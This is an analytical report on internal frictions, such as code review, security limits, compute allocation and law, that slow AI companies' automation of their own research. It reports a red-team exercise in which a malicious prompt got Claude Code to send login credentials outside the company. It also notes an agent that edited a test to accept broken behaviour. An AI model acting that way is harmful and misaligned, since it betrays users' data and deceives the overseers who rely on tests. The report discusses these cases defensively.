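# Frictions inside AI companies that slow the automation of AI research

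## Why AI companies are expected to automate their own work first, and what could slow them

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing, running and interpreting experiments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) already use their models this way. They give much of this work to agents, which are models that act over many steps with little or no human input in between. An agent might, for example, write code, run it and fix what fails.

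Many people in the field expect AI to take over AI research before most other work, in good part because automating it faces fewer outside obstacles. A hospital that wants a model to prescribe drugs has to deal with regulators and licensed doctors, while an AI company that wants a model to rewrite its training code mostly needs its own approval. But AI companies also have internal limits, nearly all of them self-imposed, that could slow automation. Engineers still check code before they accept it, security teams limit what agents can access, and research groups compete for the same chips. Safety rules hold back some new models, and researchers hesitate to hand over experiments that would be expensive to get wrong.

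### The argument that little stands in the way

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may well automate AI research and development (R&D) before most other work. They give four reasons: the work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a major edge over its rivals, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows and expertise in them. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

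Because the work is digital, an agent can read the code, change it, start a job and read the results on a computer, without a laboratory bench or a supplier. Improvements also return to the research process almost at once, because a company can use a better model the day it has one, while better chips typically take years of manufacturing and construction.

Clear measures of success let a company check an agent's work cheaply and train the next agent on the same signal. If an agent changes the training code to make training faster, for example, the company can time the training to see whether the change worked. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive.

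I expect this premise to matter less for more senior research work, though, probably because of how the companies divide labour.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates the tasks of research engineers from those of research scientists. Engineers write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs, and much of that work can be marked pass or fail. Scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power, and there is no quick way to test whether those decisions were right.

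Staff at AI companies use the models they build. They know the models well enough to pick tasks that suit them, and because they see AI research every day, they naturally build and test new models with it in mind. One workshop participant, who works at a frontier company, described using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers often start using new models before the public can.

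Employees may also get a less restricted model than customers do. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. An internal system can also be allowed to do things that no customer's chatbot could, such as read the company's private code or launch training runs (which use many chips to produce or improve a model).

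Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike some of the effects, such as people understanding less of the research.

Chan and colleagues estimate that automating AI research could give OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they say the figure could be ten times too high or too low. By their estimate, OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. They divide this by 500,000, which is about how many tokens models used on work lasting up to eight hours in one benchmark of AI research tasks. The estimate assumes expert-level models that cost no more to run than today's. It also counts all the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, though many are busy serving customers.

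The argument has proved correct for coding, at least. According to Anthropic figures cited in the same paper, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

### What the law requires

The remaining premise is that no outsider has to approve a company's automation of its own work, which is close to true. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Some of those requirements apply to internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the public has access to it.

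*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

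Three of the framework's required topics bear directly on internal use:

- how the developer reviews its risk assessments and protections when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it secures unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft or tampering
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

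Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. None of these requirements restricts the use of AI in research. A company doesn't need government approval before using a model to develop the next one, and it must publish a report on a new model only when it gives third parties access.

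The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not restrict AI research automation either. Its duties on internal use nearly match those in California's law because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments aligned the two laws. Large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. It involves no test of the model, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

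Both laws can still restrict a company indirectly, because it has to comply with its own framework. If the company promises in its framework to run certain tests before a model gets wide internal use, skipping them breaks the law, and in New York the fine can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the company can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

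Enforcement would be hard in any case. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", that regulators receive summaries rather than the test data, and that nobody independently checks whether the summaries are accurate. The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to report, so a company could adjust an internal model daily for two months and treat each change as too small to report.

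The European Union's AI Act may reach further. It exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and development before a model goes on the market or into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) interprets the first exemption narrowly, so that a model in everyday internal use can fall under the Act. Kwon and Casper similarly think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify as exempt research. The resulting duties are mostly to assess and reduce risks, and companies have considerable latitude in how they do so.

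US federal arrangements are formally voluntary. A June executive order gives the government early access to some models but no authority to approve or block their launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In September, six companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* places within a self-regulatory framework. Trump's AI task force set the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor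 model safety'*, 2026).

The government may already be stricter in practice than its written rules require. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Neither the bill nor the current practice restricts in-house research. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would restrict that research. Government evaluators would test models before internal deployment, and a federal body could cap the growth of capabilities and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Even if it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

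### What counts as friction

Friction is any delay, cost or limit that keeps a company from letting a model do all the internal work it can do. The term is neutral, since some friction is useful. For example, a review that takes a day may be well worth the time if it catches a serious bug.

Two other things, distinct from friction, also slow automation. The first is what models cannot yet do. For instance, Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete. No change in company policy would fix that. The second is the physical supply of chips and electricity, which a company cannot expand quickly, whatever its managers decide.

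As a rough test, an obstacle is an internal friction if the company's leaders could remove it tomorrow by giving an order. They could waive a review or widen an agent's permissions, but they couldn't make a model smarter or build a power station overnight.

The supply of chips limits a company's total compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, and that limit is not friction. But managers decide which teams get the chips, so when a team waits because managers gave them to another project, the wait is friction. Leaders could end it for that team immediately, but only by making someone else wait.

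Distrust is harder to classify. When a researcher keeps an experiment away from an agent, the obstacle is friction if the agent would have done it well, but the agent's ability if it would have botched it. Often nobody finds out which it was, because nobody had the agent run the experiment for comparison.

Chan and colleagues use "frictions" more broadly. They name at least four: diminishing returns to research, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. Most of these would remain in a company with no internal rules. They conclude that automation could overcome the frictions they name, but they don't list review queues, access limits, safety rules or distrust, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether automation could overcome those too.

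### One project from idea to large run

In a hypothetical project, a researcher suspects that showing a model its hardest training examples last would let it learn the same material with less compute. The project stages below extend the four used in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026): choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

A research project starts with an idea, and because an agent could propose a hundred, someone has to choose among them. The friction at this step is distrust of the agent's research taste, meaning its ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth the effort and which results to trust. Models already have some of this ability. In an early experiment that the same paper cites, they predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than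 human experts.

Next, an agent writes the code. Safety rules may determine whether the agent can be the company's newest model or has to be an older one, and security limits restrict which code and data it can read. If the code that sets the order of the training examples is in a restricted area, a person has to step in or grant access.

The finished change then goes to code review, where a person or program other than its author checks it. Only then can the team merge it (accept it into the shared codebase). Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, and Anthropic has reported that review became a bottleneck.

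After the code is merged, the project waits for chips. Competition for compute has its most direct effect at this stage, because the same chips could serve customers or train the next flagship model. The time the experiment takes to run is not itself friction. However, security limits cause delays again if the agent lacks permission to start, stop or restart jobs on the training cluster and has to wait for a person to do it.

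After an experiment, an agent can graph the results and write a summary in minutes, but a researcher who doubts the summary will go back to the raw results and perhaps repeat part of the experiment.

The last step is deciding whether to try the method in a much larger run. A mistake at this stage could waste a great many chips for weeks, compared with a few chips for a day in a small test, so distrust is strongest here. Teams must also compete for compute again, this time for much more of it, and safety rules may require additional tests if the run would produce a more capable model.

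### How much one slow stage can cost

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors, gives a way to calculate what these stages do to the whole. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the share of time that part took:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the overall speedup.

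Suppose the project takes 10 working days: 4 of coding, 1 of review, 3 of waiting for chips and running the experiment, and 2 of analysis and decision-making. Coding is 40% of the time, so p is 0.4. If an agent codes 8 times faster, the 4 days become half a day and the project takes 6.5 days. The formula gives a speedup of 1 / (0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.54. Even if coding took no time, the other 6 days would remain, so the speedup cannot exceed 1.67.

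| Case | Coding | Review | Waiting and running | Analysis and decision | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Coding 8 times faster | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 1.54 |
| Instant coding | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Coding 8 times faster, review takes twice as long | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 1.33 |
| Coding 8 times faster, waiting and running halved | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 2.00 |

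The last two rows show how friction changes the result. If faster coding produces so much code that review takes two days, the project loses more than a third of its gain. If the company halves the time spent waiting and running, the project gains more than it would from making coding instant.

The law is a limited guide because it describes one project whose steps follow each other, while a researcher with good agents can run several projects at once. While one experiment waits for chips, another can be in review. Output then depends less on how long each project takes than on how many projects the reviewers and chips can handle in a week. A company can also change the mix of steps, for example by using agents to design better experiments that need fewer chips, though that substitution has limits. A rule that holds back a new model keeps the team working at the older model's speed for as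 long as it applies, rather than adding a step to the project as a queue does.

Experts disagree about how well the law describes AI research. Toner and colleagues describe several possible dynamics. Some fit the law, with progress limited by how fast the work that AI cannot do gets done. In another, AI keeps taking over more of the work and no bottleneck lasts long. They found that new evidence may not resolve the disagreement, because observers can see the same thing as a bottleneck or as a source of future growth.

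Unlike other bottlenecks, frictions are something a company can choose to remove, and the benefit of removing them grows as the rest of the work speeds up. In the original project, review took one day out of ten. If everything except review became 8 times faster, the project would take just over two days, and the one day of review would be 47% of that time.

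## Code review when AI writes most of the code

By June 2026, human code review had become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of how much of its work Claude already does. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and engineers still had to check it. By October, one product team was merging some changes without requiring human approval.

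### From proposed change to merge

An engineer or agent proposes a change by opening a pull request (Meta calls it a diff), which contains the edited lines and explains their purpose. Software then builds the program and runs automated tests on it, a step called continuous integration, or CI. A reviewer comments on the edits, the author makes corrections, and the reviewer approves the result. The approved change then enters a merge queue, which reruns the tests with the change applied to the newest version of the code, because two changes that pass separately can still break something when combined.

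Any of these steps can send the change back. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) lists the usual reasons: a failed test, a review with six comments, or a conflict with something a colleague has just merged. On the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an agent commonly does this follow-up work, so the author may return to the pull request to find the first round of fixes already made.

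Software companies adopted code review because it was useful, long before anyone worried about AI. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) gives the usual reasons: engineers are more careful when they know a colleague will look at their code, and reviewers catch defects and suggest better designs. At Meta, review is also a main way for engineers to coordinate work on a very large shared codebase.

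The coordination that happens when engineers read and discuss each other's code is easy to undervalue. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that changing another team's storage code used to mean reading it and asking its owners questions. He thinks much of that slowness was waste, but some of it was how people found out whether they still agreed about the system. Anthropic's Claude Code team has already given up some of this coordination. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

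### Errors that don't crash anything

When a bad change reaches a website, somebody usually notices. In March 2026, the text box on the claude.ai landing page reset itself about a second after it appeared, deleting the first words that paying customers typed. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) describes complaining about the bug in public, and it was gone three days later.

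Training code can fail just as visibly. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting.

A training job that finishes normally but gives a wrong answer is worse. In the hypothetical project from the previous section, a researcher wants a model to see its hardest training examples last. If one line of code sorts the examples in reverse, the model sees the hardest ones first. The job still finishes and the model still learns, but a little less well than the researcher hoped, so the team concludes that the idea doesn't work and drops it. Conversely, if test questions leak into the training data, a useless method looks excellent, and the company may use it in a large training run. An automated test would catch either mistake only if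 someone had thought to write a test for it, and no users would report it.

There is little evidence of how often this happens at AI companies. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reports that OpenAI's automated code reviewer has protected high-value experiments and exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets that the company previously trusted, but it gives no counts. This is a good reason to review research code carefully, though there is no public estimate of how much harm careless review would do. Human reviewers can also miss errors such as a reversed sort.

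### How much more code there is to read

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The 80% figure for Claude's share of the code is probably a little low, because the company's method for attributing lines has gaps and some of the remaining lines are in machine-generated files.

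*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites an outside comparison by GitClear, a company that analyses code. GitClear found that developers who used AI daily produced about four times as much code as those who didn't, but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. Even some of that 12% may be because stronger developers adopted AI sooner.

Lines of code are a less misleading measure of reviewers' workload, though, because someone or something has to read each line whether or not it turns out to be valuable.

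Anthropic first called review a bottleneck in March 2026, in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, when output per engineer had grown 200% in a year. In June it called the problem a signature of Amdahl's law but did not say how long changes were waiting. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that the number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's main shared codebase rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September.

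That is a twelvefold increase in four months. The company can't have found twelve times as many reviewers, so either it automated most of the checking or the average change became much smaller, and probably both. Any limit that human review imposed in June was short-lived.

Other software firms report the same pressure:

- At Meta, Adams and colleagues found that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the lines in each human-merged change roughly doubled. The share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.
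- Faros AI, which sells products in this market, tracked 22,000 developers as their teams adopted AI. The median review took more than five times as long as before, and 31% more pull requests merged with no review at all, according to figures Osmani cites.
- In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, as Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

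Vendors of review tools benefit from alarming numbers, but Meta was measuring itself. Economists have begun to study the question with broader data. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard used records from the analytics company Jellyfish on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, interprets their results as support for the view that code now arrives faster than developers can read it. Frontier AI companies have unusual staff and tools, so none of these firms' figures can substitute for theirs.

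### Why delay rises sharply near capacity

A small increase in code can cause a large increase in waiting. Imagine a team of reviewers who can clear 10 changes a day on average. If the number arriving each day is *a*, the average time from submission to approval, in days, is

T = 1 / (10 − a)

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to approval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
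| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days |
| 10 or more | No stable average: the backlog keeps growing |

Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals a day increases the work by less than a fifth but quadruples the delay. The review itself takes a tenth of a day on average, and the rest is waiting. Changes arrive in clumps, and reviewers catch up during quiet periods. They have a fifth of their time free to do this at 8 arrivals a day but only a twentieth at 9.5, so the backlog from one busy morning can last for days.

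The formula comes from the simplest standard model of a queue. It assumes that changes arrive independently and at random, that review times also vary at random (many short, a few very long), and that the team works like one reviewer who takes changes in order. It also assumes that the arrival rate and review speed don't change as the queue grows, and it gives the long-run average. If review times were more uniform, waits would be shorter, but the limit would still be 10 changes a day.

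The last of these assumptions fails in both directions in real queues. Reviewers under pressure speed up by reading less. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" in Google's Office of the CTO, where developers asked for a constant stream of small approvals start clicking "Approve" by reflex. This shortens the queue but defeats some of the purpose of review.

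Waiting for review also creates new work. Ronacher (2026) notes in *The Final Bottleneck* that many pull requests can't be merged after a certain point because the surrounding code has changed. Boonstra's team had this problem when it split an enormous pull request into parts. One part depended on a second, which depended on a third, which was waiting for a reviewer in a different time zone. Conflicts multiplied in the meantime, and by the end of the week the main version of the code was broken.

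Now suppose that arrivals rise eightfold, from 8 a day to 64, while the reviewers stay the same. (Anthropic's eightfold increase is in lines of code rather than changes, so this is only an illustration.) The backlog would grow by 54 changes a day. If automated review settles a share *s* of the changes without any human involvement, people receive 64 × (1 − s), and that number is below 10 only if

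s > 1 − 10/64 ≈ 84.4%

So automated review has to settle more than 84% of changes without a human to stop the backlog growing. Near that threshold, a few percentage points make a large difference. At 80%, the backlog still grows by almost three changes a day. At 85%, the average delay is two and a half days, and at 87.5% it is back to the original half a day.

The real threshold is probably higher, because the software would settle the easy changes and leave people with the hard ones. If each remaining change takes twice as long to review, the team can clear only 5 a day, so automation has to settle more than 92% of all changes.

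### Automating the reviewer

Companies are also automating review. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. After Anthropic introduced the tool, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In March the tool only commented, and humans still decided whether to approve changes.

AI tools that only comment on a change affect the review queue very differently from tools that decide whether to accept it. Comments may improve the code, but every change still waits for a person, who now has to read the comments too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The strategies developers found most useful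 included giving review more resources and having authors do more of the checking before they submit.

How far a company can trust an automated reviewer to approve or reject code changes depends on what the reviewer misses. Anthropic ran its reviewer on past changes and found that it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai. The code was by engineers whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world at building such systems, and the bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them is a real improvement on the old process.

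The test is much weaker evidence for removing the human reviewer. It covered only bugs that got past people, so it can't show how the software would have done on all the bugs that people stopped. A company would need to know that before dropping human review. The test also drew on incidents at a consumer website, so its sample would not have included an error that quietly spoiled an experiment. Finally, Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers missed in their own code, whereas Claude now writes most of the code that the reviewer reads.

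A caught bug also has to lead to a correction. At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The company deliberately made that reviewer cautious about commenting, since developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. In its design a comment is worth making when this sum is large:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

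A reviewer that follows this rule will stay silent about some real bugs when it is unsure. That is sensible if a person will read the code anyway, but it makes silence a poor substitute for approval. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. This may already be happening in the wider industry. Orosz reports in *The Pulse* hearing from developers whose colleagues simply approve a change when the AI has no real comments.

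### When author and reviewer share blind spots

Human review works partly because two people rarely make the same mistake. An agent that reviews code written by another copy of the same model may lack that advantage. If each reviewing agent misses one serious bug in three, five agents that make mistakes independently would all miss only one in 243, but five agents that miss the same bugs would still miss one in three.

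Anthropic's process is somewhere between those extremes, and people disagree about where. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, writes that its reviewing agents do not share biases and blind spots, because each has its own narrow task and context. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a critique of the October account, the developer paddo (2026) replies that every reviewer in the process is still Claude. Osmani, who co-wrote the October account, had warned in June that models from the same family have correlated blind spots.

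Different instructions surely help with errors of attention, but they can't do much about things the model doesn't know or consistently misjudges. paddo has some data on these errors. In 51 cases, a model from another developer reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed it, and in 29 of them the second model found a serious bug. The numbers are rough, as paddo says. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, Claude had run at medium effort, and some code changed between the two reviews. Claude also judged which findings were real, and it rejected about one in four.

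OpenAI's evidence is more systematic. It uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known bugs from OpenAI's own codebase, and it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in the agent's code. When they gave it less computation, its performance also fell faster on the agent's code. Shared blind spots could explain this pattern, but so could the agent's code being harder to check. The gap was modest in everyday use, where 46% of comments on fully agent-written pull requests led to a change, compared with 53% for human-written ones. The team took this as a sign that oversight had not weakened much. It also watches for the model learning to game its own checks, but has no clean way to measure this.

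Most software firms can easily have a model from a different developer review their code to catch problems the first model misses. Osmani describes one engineer's trial in which four competing review tools commented on 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places drew comments from only one tool. Some of those comments were surely noise, but the tools clearly differed in what they flagged. AI companies have a reason to hesitate that other firms lack, because a rival's model would have to read their private code. They could avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on their own machines. Some Google DeepMind employees may already use Claude Code, according to a Business Insider report cited in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

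Tests check code without relying on any model's review, provided the agent can't rewrite them. Osmani describes an agent breaking a feature and then editing the test to accept the broken behaviour, so he advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code.

### Which changes still need a person

Companies have settled on sorting changes by risk, and the Claude Code team does this extensively. Agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate security review follows. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none. According to paddo, changes to billing, the automatic updater and the CI files always need human approval, and an agent's approval never substitutes for it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

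Wang reports that from June to September the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. The total number of reversals may have risen or fallen, because exactly twice as many merges with a reversal rate exactly 40% lower would mean 20% more reversals. The review process also has delays. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of automated review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

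Clinton writes that entire codebases elsewhere at Anthropic have strict human approval processes, and that the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". People also check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward the risky ones. Clinton doesn't say whether training code requires human review.

At Meta, a system called RADAR lets some changes merge without human review if they come from an approved source, have a low predicted risk of causing an incident and pass a review by a language model. The model must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that every edit is of a safe kind, such as removing dead code or adding tests. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, but the limit can be 50% for automated sources with a clean record over 60 days. People must still review open-source code, code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley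 Act (a US law on financial reporting) and any change in which the model finds a warning sign.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviews are reverted a third as often as other changes and cause incidents a fiftieth as often. Because RADAR picks low-risk changes, most of that difference could come from the selection, and they say it is not a causal estimate. RADAR's median review time was 35% shorter than that for human-reviewed changes.

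RADAR approves about 60% of the changes eligible for it, well below the 84% in the queue example, but Meta's volume has grown less than eightfold. Each developer produces about three times as much code as a year earlier, counting growth in both the number of changes and the lines per change. By that rough measure, automation would have to handle about two-thirds of the code to keep the human workload level.

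A system like Meta's would be harder to trust with research code. Its risk score mainly predicts production incidents, and a change that reverses the order of the training examples doesn't cause one. A company could train a similar score on past research errors, but only on errors that someone had found.

Google keeps people more involved, at least formally. It says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it. Boonstra's team avoids 12-hour delays by letting reviewers in other time zones approve a change on the condition that it passes its tests. Amazon now requires senior engineers to sign off on junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes.

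*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team at the other extreme. Agents wrote all of the code for its internal product, about a million lines. Human review is optional, and agents often merge their own changes. Three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months. The bottleneck became people's capacity to test the product. The team also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until it automated that work. Lopopolo cautions that other teams shouldn't expect the same result without a similar investment in tools.

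The team justifies having so few checks by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That holds for an internal product whose users report problems and whose developers can fix them the same day. For code that controls a training run lasting weeks, a correction may mean restarting the run, and a day of review is a short delay by comparison. Small experiments are closer to Lopopolo's case, since researchers can rerun them with little compute if they notice that something went wrong.

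## Security limits on who and what may touch training systems

Security limits determine which files an agent can read, which machines it can use and where it can send data, so they affect its work before code review does. In May 2025, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for a new model, and every attacker on its list was a person or a group of people. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were applying similar controls to their own agents, which need much of the same access as the researchers they work for.

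### What companies protect, and from whom

Model weights get some of the strictest protection, because anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief could run the model on other machines, beyond the reach of the company's monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic wrote the Level 3 security standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed it.

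Companies also guard their training code and research secrets, which could help a rival build a comparable model. They need to protect their clusters too, the large groups of connected chips on which they train and test models, because someone who controls a cluster can copy what is on it or stop the work.

Anthropic's standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic had widened the insider exclusion earlier the same month. Before that, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

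So the standard did not promise to stop a trusted researcher from stealing the weights. An agent that works on training systems is in much the same position, since it has legitimate access and could do a lot of damage with it. Clinton writes that Anthropic now treats its agents as a new type of insider threat.

Agents also give outsiders a new way into a company's systems. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read, and the agent may carry them out with whatever access its user gave it.

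### Access by need, and approval by two people

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access that its job requires. A stolen password or a careless command then affects only one part of the company's systems. But the limits also slow work that involves more than one team. A researcher who suspects that another team's data code is spoiling her experiment has to ask for permission before she can look at it.

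SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises Financial Times reporting, describes a system at OpenAI called "tenting". Only people cleared for a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting for its o1 model, and the rules reportedly slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, adding that OpenAI later began clearing more people for the particular things they needed.

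Those accounts come from unnamed people and include no estimate of the time lost, but they suggest that much of the delay came from coarse rules, which OpenAI could refine without giving up secrecy. Coarse rules would probably slow agents more than people, because an employee without access might at least know whom to ask, while an agent may not find out that the missing code exists.

For access to model weights, Anthropic also requires a second person's approval. An employee has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get the approval at the time of the request, and the access expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account is therefore much less likely to reach the weights, but legitimate work has to wait whenever the second person is busy or asleep. The wait holds up more work when an agent could otherwise have worked through the night.

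Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. It uses Claude to help with routine reviews and reports that these measures did not significantly reduce engineering speed. It gives no measurement, and the claim covers only code changes. Two-person approval and network limits could slow work more.

### Limits on data leaving the network

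Weights are very large files, and Anthropic uses their size against thieves by limiting how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold them. The time needed to copy a file out is

T = file size / permitted rate

If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which gives the security team far longer to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

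The limit slows legitimate transfers by the same factor. A researcher moving 10 gigabytes of experimental results across that boundary would wait more than two hours at the lower rate, versus eight seconds at the higher one. Companies can shorten these waits by moving the analysis inside the boundary, so only the conclusions have to leave. But a speed limit does little to protect research secrets, because a description of a new training method may fit on one page.

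Anthropic called its bandwidth controls preliminary in 2025. It expected to lower the limits over time and thought it might eventually have to keep model weights on networks with no outside connection. The work had an immediate benefit because it made engineers find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

Other network limits restrict where data can go. OpenAI (2026) reports that its network policy for running its coding agent, Codex, allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic has moved its coding to remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), where agents can connect only to approved destinations. According to Clinton, the move was relatively painless. An agent that needs an unusual software package or a page of documentation may still have to stop and ask for approval.

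An internal exercise at Anthropic showed why security can't depend only on a well-behaved model. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that told it to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented this, because the instruction appeared to come from the user.

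### Isolated environments and permitted commands

A sandbox is an environment that isolates running code from the rest of a computer or network. If an agent deletes the wrong files inside a sandbox, it destroys only what the sandbox contains. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. This could be a nuisance for research, because an experiment often needs a tool or dataset that the last one did not.

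Isolation can also save time. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that allowed changes inside a project folder and blocked the network by default. Because this limited the harm the agent could do, it could do more without asking, and users saw 84% fewer permission requests.

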